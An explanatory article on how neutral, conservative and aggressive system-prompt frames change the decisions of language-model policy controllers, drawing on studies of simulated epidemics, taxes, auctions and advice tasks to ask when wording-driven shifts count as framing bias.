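# How neutral, conservative and aggressive system prompts change the decisions of language-model policy controllers

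## What a language-model policy controller is and what its system prompt does

A policy controller is a program that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action that affects the next state. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again. Engineers usually write the rule for choosing actions by hand or have a program learn it by trial and error. In recent years researchers have also used large language models as controllers. These are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The model receives a written description of the state and writes an action. Experimenters have used such controllers to manage simulated epidemics, taxes, supply chains and trading accounts.

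The developer describes the controller's job in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any observation or request. Much of a system prompt is information, such as the rules and the list of allowed actions. The frame is the part that sets a role, a tone or an attitude to risk. A neutral frame states the task without asking for caution or boldness. A conservative frame tells the model to put avoiding a named loss first, while an aggressive frame urges it to pursue a named gain or target hard and accept more risk to get it.

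Changing the frame can change what the model decides even when the state, the rules and the available actions stay the same. It is harder to say how large that shift is, which way it goes and when it is objectionable. No standard benchmark appears to test one controller under neutral, conservative and aggressive frames, so the evidence comes from separate studies of epidemics, supply chains, trading, driving, navigation and software tools, each with its own task and models.

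### One step of the loop

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play Jennifer, the mayor of a city of one million people facing an epidemic. Once a week, the model sets the city's shutdown level, from 0% (fully open) to 100% (fully shut). The rest is an ordinary epidemic simulation, whose equations move people day by day from susceptible to exposed to infectious to recovered.

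The mayor first acts in week 6, after the simulator reports one case in week 5 and a shutdown level of 0%. A program then assembles the text that the model receives. The text starts with a description of the mayor, Jennifer (late forties, pragmatic, democratically elected, "ambitious yet cautious"), and a guiding principle. Next come last week's figures, five remembered weeks picked at random with a preference for recent ones, and instructions for the reply. The model must return a JSON object, a machine-readable record with named fields, containing a forecast of cases with no shutdown, a sentence or two of reasoning, the chosen shutdown percentage, and a second forecast under that choice. In the example that Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan print, the model forecasts three cases either way and keeps the city open. The program extracts the chosen percentage, 0, from the reply, runs the equations for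 seven days, and puts the new case count into next week's text.

In symbols, one step is

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t, f)$$

Here $t$ is the step number, and each of the mayor's steps is a week. The state $s_t$ is everything the model receives about the situation in week $t$: the cases, last week's shutdown and the remembered weeks. The frame is $f$. Given the state and frame, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action $a$, and $\sim$ means that the action $a_t$ is drawn at random from those probabilities. The simulator then computes $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and $a_t$. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the controller receives next.

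This notation is close to what others use. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, write $\pi_{\text{LLM}}(s_t)$ for a model that gets only the current state and $\pi_{\text{LLM}}(s_t, m_t)$ for one that also gets a memory. Here, $s_t$ includes the mayor's memory. *O3D* (2023), which describes a method for improving a controller's prompt from recorded runs, treats the base prompt as a parameter of the policy, alongside the model's trained weights. The frame $f$ is likewise part of $\pi$ here, because changing even one sentence of it gives a different policy with the same model weights.

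GPT-5 nano runs at a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are), so the same prompt can produce different shutdown levels on different runs. The effect of a frame is therefore a difference between two distributions of actions at the same state, and one run under each frame gives little information about it.

The state, including the amount of text, also has to stay the same. Yang and colleagues had a model move through a small grid to a goal. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 98% of episodes with a plain description of the task. It succeeded in 33% after the experimenters added instructions to reason step by step, several kinds of feedback on its moves, and summaries of its own strategy. Random moves succeeded in 44%. Newer models may handle the additions far better, but if a "cautious" prompt is also longer or contains more information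 than the prompt it is compared with, the comparison no longer isolates $f$.

Vendors divide up standing instructions in slightly different ways. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, "system" messages come from OpenAI and "developer" messages come from the application builder. A developer message outranks anything a user types, while text from a tool has no authority of its own. Here, "system prompt" covers both system and developer messages. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan resend the whole text each week, so the unchanging part serves as the system prompt in their study. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, even a single sentence that sets a role makes a difference, so a frame need not be long to have an effect.

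### What moved the mayor

With the study's settings, one infected person early in the outbreak infects two others on average. A shutdown level $G$, written as a fraction, multiplies that number by $1 - 0.8G$. At a 50% shutdown, each case leads to 1.2 new ones and the epidemic grows, while at 70% the number is 0.88 and the epidemic shrinks. The break-even point is 62.5%, so a system prompt that raised the mayor's shutdown level from 50% to 70% could turn a growing epidemic into a shrinking one.

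Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, however, did not vary the frame. They built two versions of the city. In World 1, only the mayor's restrictions slow the disease, while in World 2 people also become more careful on their own as cases rise. In each world they ran four set-ups ten times each, for 80 simulated years in all. The first was the base mayor. The second added a paragraph on epidemic dynamics, which explains in plain language that infections lead to more infections, that the disease slows as fewer people are left to infect, and that stronger shutdowns reduce later infections at an economic cost. The third averaged the numbers from ten separate replies each week, and the fourth combined the averaging with the added paragraph.

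| Set-up | World 1: cases over the year, against the base mayor | World 2: cases over the year, against the base mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Added paragraph | about a third fewer | about a third fewer |
| Ten replies averaged | about a third more | slightly more |
| Both | about half as many | about a third fewer |

A few sentences of text thus cut a year's cases by a third, although the weekly changes were small. In a regression on 1,920 weekly decisions per world that controlled for recent cases, the previous week's shutdown and the retrieved memories, the paragraph was associated with 1.9 percentage points more shutdown in World 1 and 3.1 points more in World 2. The previous week's shutdown level was the strongest predictor of the current week's, so a small early increase carried forward into later weeks.

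The paragraph contains true information about how the simulated city works. The World 1 version includes the fact that residents ignore the disease unless the government steps in. That gives a controller good reason to act sooner, whatever its attitude to risk, so the result should not be read as a framing effect. The study is good evidence that text affects this controller's decisions, but it doesn't show how much a change of attitude would affect them, because Jennifer's personality stayed the same in all 80 runs.

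The base prompt is not neutral either. Its guiding principle is "The default stance should be to keep the city open", with restrictions only when case numbers clearly justify them. The prompt's figures also favour staying open, though less obviously. For scale, the prompt includes a figure of seven hundred cases a week for flu season. The epidemic figure beside it is labelled as the week's number of cases, but it is a daily average over the past seven days. A model that takes both numbers at face value will compare a seventh of the week's cases with a full week of flu.

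The prompt describes a mayor who balances public health against the economy, but Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan scored the runs on cases, forecast errors and reduced transmission, with no measure of economic loss. A mayor who shut everything in week 6 and never reopened would almost certainly have had fewer cases than all four set-ups. "Better" in this study therefore means fewer infections. The results also cover only one model. GPT-4 gave inconsistent responses in preliminary trials, and the two researchers did not compare the models systematically.

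*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second epidemic controller, in which each of several US states has its own model agent. The agents could change the weeks in which travellers entered a state, but not reduce the total number. In a simulation of five states in 2020, their schedules led to 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than the policies the states actually followed. The system guidance in their prompts sets the objective as mitigating the spread of the disease, whereas Jennifer's guidance makes an open city the default. The two controllers therefore start with different priorities for much the same problem, even without any added instruction about caution.

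### A meat tax with a yardstick

*Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) has an independent standard for a good decision, which the mayor study lacks. The researchers connected a version of GPT-4 to a simulation of European land use and gave it the single aim of holding meat production at its starting level by changing a tax, while demand (which the model was not shown) kept rising. At each decision the model picked one of eleven tax changes, from −5 to +5. For comparison, the researchers ran the simulation with no tax, and again with a sequence of taxes from a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and recombines the best candidates over many rounds. The algorithm's result is a useful benchmark, but the comparison is unequal because the algorithm could search over the whole run, while the model had only the record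 so far.

With no policy, meat supply overshot the target by about 140% by year 70. With the basic model agent, the overshoot peaked between 100% and 120%, then fell steadily towards zero once demand stopped rising. The optimised taxes kept supply close to the target throughout, but they swung from year to year in a way no real government would attempt. Zeng and colleagues deliberately set the target unrealistically low to put the agents under pressure.

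Small changes to the prompt made a large difference here as well. The basic agent had to give its reasoning before its action. When Zeng and colleagues reversed that order, the agent never brought supply to the target, and its words and actions became inconsistent. At one point it suggested a moderate tax cut and then chose an increase of two levels. Jennifer's reply format also puts the reasoning first, before the shutdown percentage. An agent that could learn from its own record moved the tax in small steps and met the target. Another version had the model play five roles in a negotiation, among them a meat producer and an environmentalist, with a government official making the final choice. The official never moved the tax by more than two levels, and supply strayed further from the target than under the basic agent. This is closer to a framing effect than anything in the mayor study,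 since the roles changed while the goal stayed the same. But this version also added a five-way conversation, so either the roles or the conversation could have caused the cautious tax changes.

Language models have done better in other tax experiments. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model that set taxes in a simulated economy reached about the same social welfare as a baseline built on the economist Emmanuel Saez's theory of optimal taxation. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a model planner beat a Saez baseline in a different simulation. The gap in the land-use study therefore can't be assumed to apply to language-model controllers in general.

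Zeng and colleagues also had a serious problem with the reply format. Their program looked for the tax change between hashtags, but the model did not reliably put it there. A badly formatted reply can halt a simulation. If one frame produces more such replies than another and the experimenter drops them, the remaining decisions no longer represent either frame fairly.

### Three frames for one mayor

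Suppose, then, that someone ran the mayor simulation again and varied only the frame. The personality and the keep-the-city-open principle would have to go, since they lean on every version. The shared text would state the task: the city, the weekly choice from 0% to 100%, and the two aims of limiting illness and limiting economic harm. The model, its settings, the case figures, the memories and the reply format would all stay fixed. One of these invented lines would then complete the prompt:

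- Neutral: "Choose the shutdown level for this week."
- Conservative: "Choose the shutdown level for this week. Be conservative: put avoiding deaths from the disease first."
- Aggressive: "Choose the shutdown level for this week. Be aggressive: push hard to reopen every business, and accept more risk of infection to do it."

The words "deaths" and "reopen" lead us to expect the conservative mayor to close more than the neutral one and the aggressive mayor to close less. The labels "conservative" and "aggressive" don't determine the direction by themselves, because swapping "deaths" and "reopen" would reverse the expectation.

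| Label | Loss or target that the frame names | Expected change in shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | deaths from the disease | up |
| Conservative | lost jobs and failed businesses | down |
| Aggressive | every business open | down |
| Aggressive | no new cases | up |

These expectations come from the meaning of the words, not from measurements, but they are enough to show that the description "the conservative prompt" can't be compared across studies. The literature uses both "conservative" and "aggressive" loosely. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan write that the better-informed mayor intervened "more aggressively", meaning that it restricted business sooner and harder, which many people would call cautious. Zeng and colleagues call a tax change conservative when it is small, in either direction, so a conservative agent facing a fast-growing oversupply of meat lets the oversupply grow. Anthropic's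 guide uses "aggressive" for forceful wording, such as an instruction in capital letters that the model must use a tool. Economists use "conservative" more precisely and define it by the central banker's loss function, in which a conservative banker puts more weight on stable inflation than society as a whole does.

Every study of cautious prompts therefore has to state which loss its prompt mentions, but the result can still be ambiguous. A city council may have every right to tell its mayor to put deaths first, and a mayor who then chooses a higher shutdown level is simply following that instruction. The three invented lines also change the goal from preventing deaths to reopening at the same time as they change the attitude from caution to boldness. If the two mayors chose different shutdown levels, either change could equally explain the difference.

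## When a change caused by wording counts as a bias

If a mayor closed more of the city because a memo read "70% of shops close" where it usually reads "30% of shops stay open", the council would have reason to complain. It would have none if she were following its instruction to put deaths first, although words changed the decision there too. The argument that a change caused by wording is a bias has three premises:

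1. A controller's decision should depend only on the state, the objective and the constraints.
2. Changing the frame leaves the state, the objective and the constraints as they were.
3. Changing the frame changes the decision.

If all three premises are true, the decision depends on something it shouldn't, and the change is a bias. Anyone can check premise 3 with enough repeated runs. Premise 1 sounds like common sense but rests on an unstated assumption. Premise 2 is the most problematic, because "be aggressive" looks very much like a statement about the objective.

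Framing bias is therefore a change in decisions caused by wording that the stated objective, rules and state do not justify. In symbols, suppose that $f$ and $f'$ are two frames that convey the same objective and constraints. A controller without framing bias satisfies

$$\pi(a \mid s, f) = \pi(a \mid s, f')$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. The definition compares two wordings with each other, and neither has to be the neutral one. Nor does it imply that either decision is wrong. A shutdown of 60% and a shutdown of 65% may both be defensible, and the phrasing of a memo is still a bad way to choose between them.

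### Where the argument comes from

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration that wording can change a choice in 1981. They asked participants to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. The first program would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Other participants read the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. People tend to choose the certain program when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

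Tversky and Kahneman treated this as a failure of rationality, since redescribing an outcome in an equivalent way shouldn't change anyone's choice, a principle decision theorists call description invariance. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, found the effect again with a slightly modified version of the problem: 71% chose the certain program under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording. But they argue that this doesn't show irrationality, because description invariance assumes that a rational person's preferences are complete (they rank every pair of options) and that the choice of words conveys nothing relevant.

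Premise 1 relies on an unstated assumption of completeness, which means that the objective settles how any two options compare. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure in mind. Likewise, a mayor told to limit both illness and economic harm has no set rate for trading one off against the other. If the objective doesn't settle whether 50% or 70% is better, and the mayor chooses 50% under one wording and 70% under another, neither choice is a mistake.

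That defence is fair for a person choosing for herself, but it works less well for a controller that acts for somebody else. A council that left the trade-off open did not give the decision to whoever words the memo, yet if the effect of wording is systematic, that person can change the city's policy without a vote. Premise 1 therefore holds for controllers in a modest form. When the objective leaves a choice open, something has to settle it, and the choice between equivalent wordings is a poor basis for doing so.

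### What the wording tells the model

The second assumption causes more problems. Two logically equivalent sentences can still carry different information, because speakers don't pick their words at random. McKenzie and colleagues call this information leakage, and use the example of a measuring cup with water at the halfway line. People are more likely to call the cup "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably conclude that someone has poured water out. In the same way, a doctor who mentions an 85% survival rate rather than 15% mortality probably thinks that the treatment compares well with others.

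Language models learn from text that people wrote with such habits, so they probably take those habits into account. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on models that grade text, points out that a paraphrase with the same literal content can still signal what the writer cares about, for example through a formal register or a spelled-out detail.

An instruction such as "be aggressive" states the operator's attitude to risk outright, and that attitude is part of the objective. The operator wrote the system prompt, has the authority to set the goal, and would be annoyed if the model ignored the instruction. Premise 2 is therefore false in this case, and the argument fails.

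Whether a change in decisions counts as a bias therefore depends largely on what kind of wording changed. Four cases need to be treated separately, and a single line in the mayor's prompt can produce any of them. The example lines below are invented.

| Kind of wording | Line in the mayor's prompt | Does the argument reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logically equivalent | "A 70% shutdown leaves 30% of business running", in place of "A 70% shutdown stops 70% of business" | Yes, unless the choice of words carries relevant information |
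| Explicit risk preference | "Accept more infections to keep businesses open." | Only where the response goes beyond the instruction |
| Role that implies a preference | "You are a mayor who once ran an intensive-care ward." | It depends on why the operator chose the role |
| Irrelevant tone | "City hall is furious about last night's football result." | Yes |

### Equivalent wording

The largest effect comes from a voting problem. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) put the same dilemma to each of 82 models from 11 families, 20 times in each of two wordings, for 3,280 responses. Everyone alive must choose A or B. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B survive only if enough others also choose B. The first wording opens with the guarantee that choosing A means survival, then gives the condition under which people who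 choose B die. The second omits the guarantee and states that people who choose B die if more than half choose A, and that everyone survives if more than half choose B.

Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% of responses to the second. Excluding refusals and other unusable replies, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The three DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance.

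A shift of 64.5 percentage points is enormous, but it isn't quite clear evidence of bias. The two wordings differ slightly in logic, since the second leaves an exact tie undefined and only implies that A-choosers live when A wins. The right vote also depends partly on what other people will do, and if they are all reading the same text, its wording is evidence about that. A text that presents B as the way for everyone to survive will presumably attract B votes, which makes B safer to choose. Some of the shift could therefore be sensible coordination, which Wang and Zhang's design can't separate from a plain response to the words.

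The replies also had to be a single letter. The share of B replies rose from 0.3% to 25.4% in models whose reasoning was visible, and from 5.4% to 81.1% in models whose reasoning wasn't. Reasoning was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the models may explain part of this contrast.

Advice about risky decisions avoids the voting problem's difficulty because the outcome doesn't depend on other readers. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each, someone is considering a consequential step, such as a treatment or an investment, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. The gain wording gives that chance, while the loss wording gives the chance that the good outcome will not happen, so "80% chance of success" becomes "20% chance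 of not succeeding". Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to recommend for or against the step, or reply that they were uncertain.

The recommendation changed category in 32.41% of 6,644 matched comparisons. The rate ranged from about 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33%. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%, and nearly all the changes involved "uncertain". Most changes made the advice more negative under the loss wording, with 1,301 going from uncertain to no and 681 from yes to uncertain.

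Random variation between replies explains only a little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and 32 scenarios, Zhang and colleagues generated every reply three times. The category changed in 36.81% of matched comparisons with the original templates, and in 34.20% after they rewrote the prompts in a conversational style. By comparison, two replies to the same conversational prompt differed 7.12% of the time.

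The scenarios are synthetic and mostly don't specify what the person wants, so there are no correct answers to compare decisions against, and the objection from incomplete preferences applies in full. It is also unclear what a move to "uncertain" would mean for a controller, because a mayor has to set some shutdown level every week. An uncertain model might leave the level unchanged or shut the city to be safe.

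In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four problems (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire) that, like Tversky and Kahneman's, force a choice between a safe option and a gamble. Each problem had a gain version and a loss version. When asked to answer directly, every model chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1 chose it every time under the gain wording and 38% of the time under the loss wording. The gaps mostly shrank when the models could first read a few cards with details about the options. But most of the details counted against the gamble, so the cards may have pushed models towards the safe option in both versions without making them less sensitive to wording.

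Information leakage is a weaker justification for the framing effect in the disease problem. The two options are either both worded as gains or both worded as losses, so the writer's choice of wording would have to favour one of them, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown how it does. They also report the objection that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. When the psychologist Anton Kühberger added that those 400 would not be saved, the framing effect in people disappeared.

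Not every model has the weakness. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on simple gambles with explicit payoffs and probabilities. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely responded to gain and loss wording, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 responded strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance did not carry over to the advice study, where its recommendation changed category about a third of the time. A plausible explanation is that a model can compute the expected payoff of a gamble over dollars, while a decision about surgery or a career change has no single number to compute, and most policy problems are more like the career change.

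### Obeying an instruction too much

If the operator does write "accept more infections to keep businesses open", a model that chooses a lower shutdown level is following the instruction, and the argument for bias does not apply. It applies again if the model does more than the instruction covers. To test for that, one can check whether the instruction also changes choices where the preference is irrelevant, or compare the size of the response with the size of the request.

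Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, turned both ideas into measures for text rewriting, where a user might ask for a more formal text and get one that is also longer. They represent a text as a point whose coordinates are attributes such as formality and length. Roughly,

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\text{size of the requested change}}$$

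$$\text{side effects} = \frac{\text{size of the unrequested change}}{\text{size of the whole change}}$$

The same calculation applies to a policy. If the council wants the shutdown lowered by 10 points and the mayor lowers it by 25, the error is 15 and miscalibration is 1.5. If she lowers it by exactly 10 but also makes an unwanted 10-point cut to the testing budget, the whole change is $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$ and the side-effects measure is about 0.71. That would be a large side effect for a policy, but the best Llama model in Chang and colleagues' rewriting tests had a similar median, 0.718.

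For decisions, the most careful test of spillover is the "neutrality gap" study by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They had models choose on behalf of an imaginary user and changed one trait of that user, such as a taste for risk. Then they looked at choices that the trait shouldn't affect, such as whether the user takes a bright orange phone case or a grey one. With two options, their measure of spillover is simply the difference between two probabilities:

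$$S = \left| P(\text{orange} \mid \text{likes risk}) - P(\text{orange} \mid \text{avoids risk}) \right|$$

Ren and colleagues counted any value above 0.15 as a shift. People who like risk may really prefer loud colours, in which case the model is making a reasonable guess. To account for this, the study compared prompts that didn't mention colour with prompts that gave the user a definite colour preference and prompts that said the user had none. With no preference to guess, how often the model picks each colour shouldn't depend on the user's attitude to risk, though it needn't pick each one half the time.

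Across 477 invented decision settings and five open-weight models, a definite colour preference almost eliminated the spillover, with choices shifting in 0% to 3.6% of settings, depending on the model. When the prompt said the user had no preference, choices shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of settings. On a separate set of 160 questions, with one of the five models replaced, the range was 51% to 81%. The models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference, so they had not misread the prompt. The risk instruction also still worked where it was supposed to.

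The spillover also affected a choice where risk did matter. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and told them that the brochure colours were randomly assigned. Moving from a cautious user to a bold one raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the stable fund's was muted. With the colours swapped, the rise was 69.5 points. Three of the five models showed this gap, and the other two showed little or none.

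The study is at most suggestive for policy controllers. A model setting a shutdown level has less reason to imagine a whole personality than a model playing a consumer, and the study's choices were between two options that hardly matter. Its design would still work well for testing a policy controller. An operator could tell the mayor that the council has no preference between two equally good suppliers of test kits, and check whether "be aggressive" changes which one she picks.

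Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found spillover in second-price auctions, where it costs money. The highest bidder wins such an auction but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so her best bid is what the item is worth to her, whether she is cautious or bold. Without a prompted risk attitude, four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) bid $2.67 too little on average for items worth up to $49. When the prompt gave them a risk-averse attitude, they bid $4.71 too little. With a risk-seeking attitude, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 more than the item was worth.

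Zhu and colleagues also ran a school-choice procedure in which students always do best by ranking schools honestly. The risk-averse prompt raised the error in the rankings from 4.2% to about 18.8%. The risk-neutral prompt should have changed nothing, but it also raised the error, by a smaller amount. Some of the added error may come from mentioning gambling at all in a problem about schools. The researchers chose these models because they still make mistakes, so the figures may not apply to more capable ones.

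### How much is too much

Spillover is a clear test of bias because the correct amount is zero. Judging whether a change is proportionate requires knowing how large a change the operator wanted, and "be aggressive" doesn't specify that. A mayor who lowers the shutdown from 60% to 50% has followed the instruction, and so has one who lowers the shutdown to zero.

An operator can do better by stating what a risky bet is worth. Zhu and colleagues' risk-averse prompt describes a bidder who would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, when the average payoff is $5. A model that refuses to pay $2 for the same toss has clearly overreacted to the prompt. But the stated price helps only with bets of similar size. Economists have two common formulas for risk aversion, one in which it scales with the size of the bet and one in which it depends on the absolute sums. Both can fit the $4 price. For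 a toss worth $0 or $100, the first gives a price of $40 and the second about $8, so a model that refuses to pay $20 is too timid by the first formula and correct by the second. An instruction about small bets therefore leaves much open to interpretation when a model makes decisions for a city.

Human behaviour is another possible standard for judging bias, but a poor one. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play companies in a race to develop AI, choosing between safe work and faster, unsafe work, and compared their play with published data on people. The models followed more extreme policies, while people differed more from one another. This does not establish that the models overreacted. Pham and colleagues treat the human data as a reference, not as a target for models, and they note that the risk attitudes in their prompts are not measured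 psychological traits. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to tell people to be bold too and measure how boldly they then act.

For open-ended instructions, the test of proportion usually can't establish bias on its own. It can show that a response is larger than the operator intended, but only if the operator has specified the intended size. Otherwise, a large shift is better described as the result of an ambiguous instruction than as bias in the controller.

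### Roles and tone

A role is harder to classify than an instruction, because a change in behavior could be defended as good acting. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a gambling game and found mean risk scores of 17.5 for a rich persona, 40.2 for a middle-income one and 63.4 for a poor one. Nothing about being poor requires taking more risk, and economists usually expect people with less money to be more careful with a given sum. The model had to supply that attitude to risk itself, so an operator who mentioned poverty only to describe the budget would have increased the model's risk-taking unintentionally.

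Whether a change caused by an assigned role counts as framing bias depends on why the operator assigned the role. If the operator made the mayor a former intensive-care doctor to get more cautious decisions, the role is an indirect instruction. If the job history is only background detail, it shouldn't affect the shutdown level, and a change is bias. It is often unclear from the prompt which the operator intended, but an experimenter can remove the ambiguity by borrowing Ren and colleagues' method, stating the attitude to risk explicitly and keeping it fixed while changing the role. Any difference that remains counts as framing bias, provided that the role doesn't also bring relevant knowledge.

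A change caused by irrelevant tone counts as a bias, because the tone gives the controller no reason to decide differently. An angry remark about football doesn't alter the epidemic, the council's goals or the permitted shutdown levels. An angry remark about last week's deaths might be relevant, since it suggests what the council cares about. The evidence that tone changes decisions is mixed. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had small open models imagine an emotional scene and then play 100 rounds of a card game. Two of the four decks pay more per card but lose money over time, so a good player learns to avoid them. On average, the induced emotion made no significant difference to how well the models learned this. But anger made some combinations of model and set-up less sensitive to penalties, and in early rounds it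 sometimes led them to settle on a few decks too soon.

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) gives evidence for the opposite view. It describes a benchmark of 400 short prefixes, grouped into 13 strategies, that are meant to influence a model without changing the task. The most effective strategies were much the same across model families, which would be unlikely if models responded to the prefixes at random. However, the prefixes are meant to add weight to an instruction, while the anger in the card game had nothing to do with the cards. A controller may therefore be mostly unaffected by an irrelevant mood in its prompt but still change its decisions in response to a sentence written to influence it.

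## What a neutral prompt measures

Researchers usually report the effect of a cautious or bold prompt as a difference from a neutral one. The neutral prompt is not a zero point, because a model with no instructions about risk still has to pick a shutdown level, a price or an order, and some choices are more cautious than others. The model's default posture is how cautious or bold it is on a given task when the prompt doesn't specify. If that default is already cautious, a conservative prompt may have little left to change.

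### An auction with a cautious default

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had language models act as sellers in 60 second-price auctions. In each round, the model learned how many bidders there were (1, 4, 7 or 10) and set a reserve price, the lowest it would accept, between 0 and 100. The winner paid the higher of the reserve and the second-highest bid. If no bidder would pay the reserve, the seller earned nothing. A high reserve is the bolder choice because it earns more when only one bidder is willing to pay a high price, but it loses more sales.

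The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each played 40 sellers, with profiles based on human participants in earlier experiments. With no instruction about risk, the average reserve price was 16.1 for GPT-4o, 18.2 for Claude 3.7 and 23.4 for Claude 3.5, compared with 27.3 for people. Feng and colleagues then added a line describing the seller as either risk-seeking or risk-averse. The risk-seeking line raised the models' prices. With the risk-averse line, prices were close to those with no instruction, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are conservative by default.

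Compared with the neutral prompt, the conservative prompt appears to have no effect and the aggressive prompt a large one. The models may have had little room to become more cautious, so this doesn't show that they ignore requests for caution. With one bidder, GPT-4o already set an average reserve of 2 under the neutral prompt, and it couldn't go below 0.

Was the default really cautious, though? The auction has a best answer for a seller who cares only about average profit. With one bidder, the seller earns the reserve $r$ whenever the bidder's limit is at least $r$. In the distribution that fits the reported profits, the chance of a limit below $r$ is $(r/100)^{1/3}$, so the expected profit is

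$$r\left[1-\left(\frac{r}{100}\right)^{1/3}\right]$$

This is highest at $r = 100 \times (3/4)^3 \approx 42$, and according to auction theory the best reserve is the same for any number of bidders. Both the models and the people were cautious by that standard.

A low reserve price could also be a mistake. Against a single bidder, a reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 on average, while a reserve of 42 earns about 10.5. The low reserve sells the item 73% of the time and the high one only 25%, so a seller might choose the low one to avoid earning nothing, or because they hadn't calculated the average earnings. With more bidders, the reserve matters much less because competition sets the price. The models' average profits were slightly above people's.

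Feng and colleagues also gave the models an inventory task, in which a vendor orders newspapers before knowing the demand. The default orders were close to the profit-maximising number. The risk-seeking instruction raised orders and the risk-averse one lowered them, so the models can respond to a request for caution. The comparison with the auction isn't exact, because the inventory instructions specified the direction ("prefer to under-order"), while the auction instruction mentioned only lower-risk prices.

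Differences in default behavior can also distort comparisons between models. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues gave two Qwen and two Gemma models a system prompt describing a moderately risk-averse character. All four chose the suitably cautious option at similar rates with the prompt, but the Qwen models already chose it more often than the Gemma models without it. The prompt therefore had a smaller measured effect on the Qwen models, even though they followed it about as well as the Gemma models did.

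### Three baselines

For the "no intervention" condition, an experimenter might leave out the system prompt, state the task without mentioning risk, or explicitly ask for risk neutrality, which means choosing the option with the best average result. "The effect of the aggressive prompt" means something different in each case because the baseline is different.

Suppose that the council has put a dollar cost on every infection and every lost day of work, so that a risk-neutral mayor has a definite aim: the lowest expected total cost. Suppose also that the mayor chooses a 35% shutdown under an aggressive prompt about reopening and 55% under a conservative prompt about deaths. With invented figures for the baselines, the effects are:

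| Baseline | Shutdown under the baseline | Effect of the aggressive prompt | Effect of the conservative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 60% | −25 points | −5 points |
| Plain task statement | 50% | −15 points | +5 points |
| Explicit risk neutrality | 40% | −5 points | +15 points |

Each framed mayor behaves the same way in every row, but the apparent effects of the two prompts change with the neutral baseline. The aggressive prompt looks five times as strong in the top row as in the bottom one, and the conservative prompt's effect changes sign. The 20-point gap between the two framed mayors stays the same, so it is the safest figure to compare across studies, though it can't show which prompt moved the model away from its default.

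If the baseline has no system prompt, the model has to guess what its job is, so the measured effect of a conservative or aggressive prompt includes the effect of telling the model its job. A plain task statement is the natural baseline for an operator who wants to know how one extra sentence about boldness will change decisions. Comparing against an explicitly risk-neutral prompt shows how much more risk the model takes than it would if it followed the averages. But an instruction to be risk-neutral is also a frame, and it affected the rankings in the school-choice experiment by Zhu and colleagues. And if the council hasn't set a rate of exchange between infections and jobs, a mayor told to "be risk-neutral" still doesn't know what to average.

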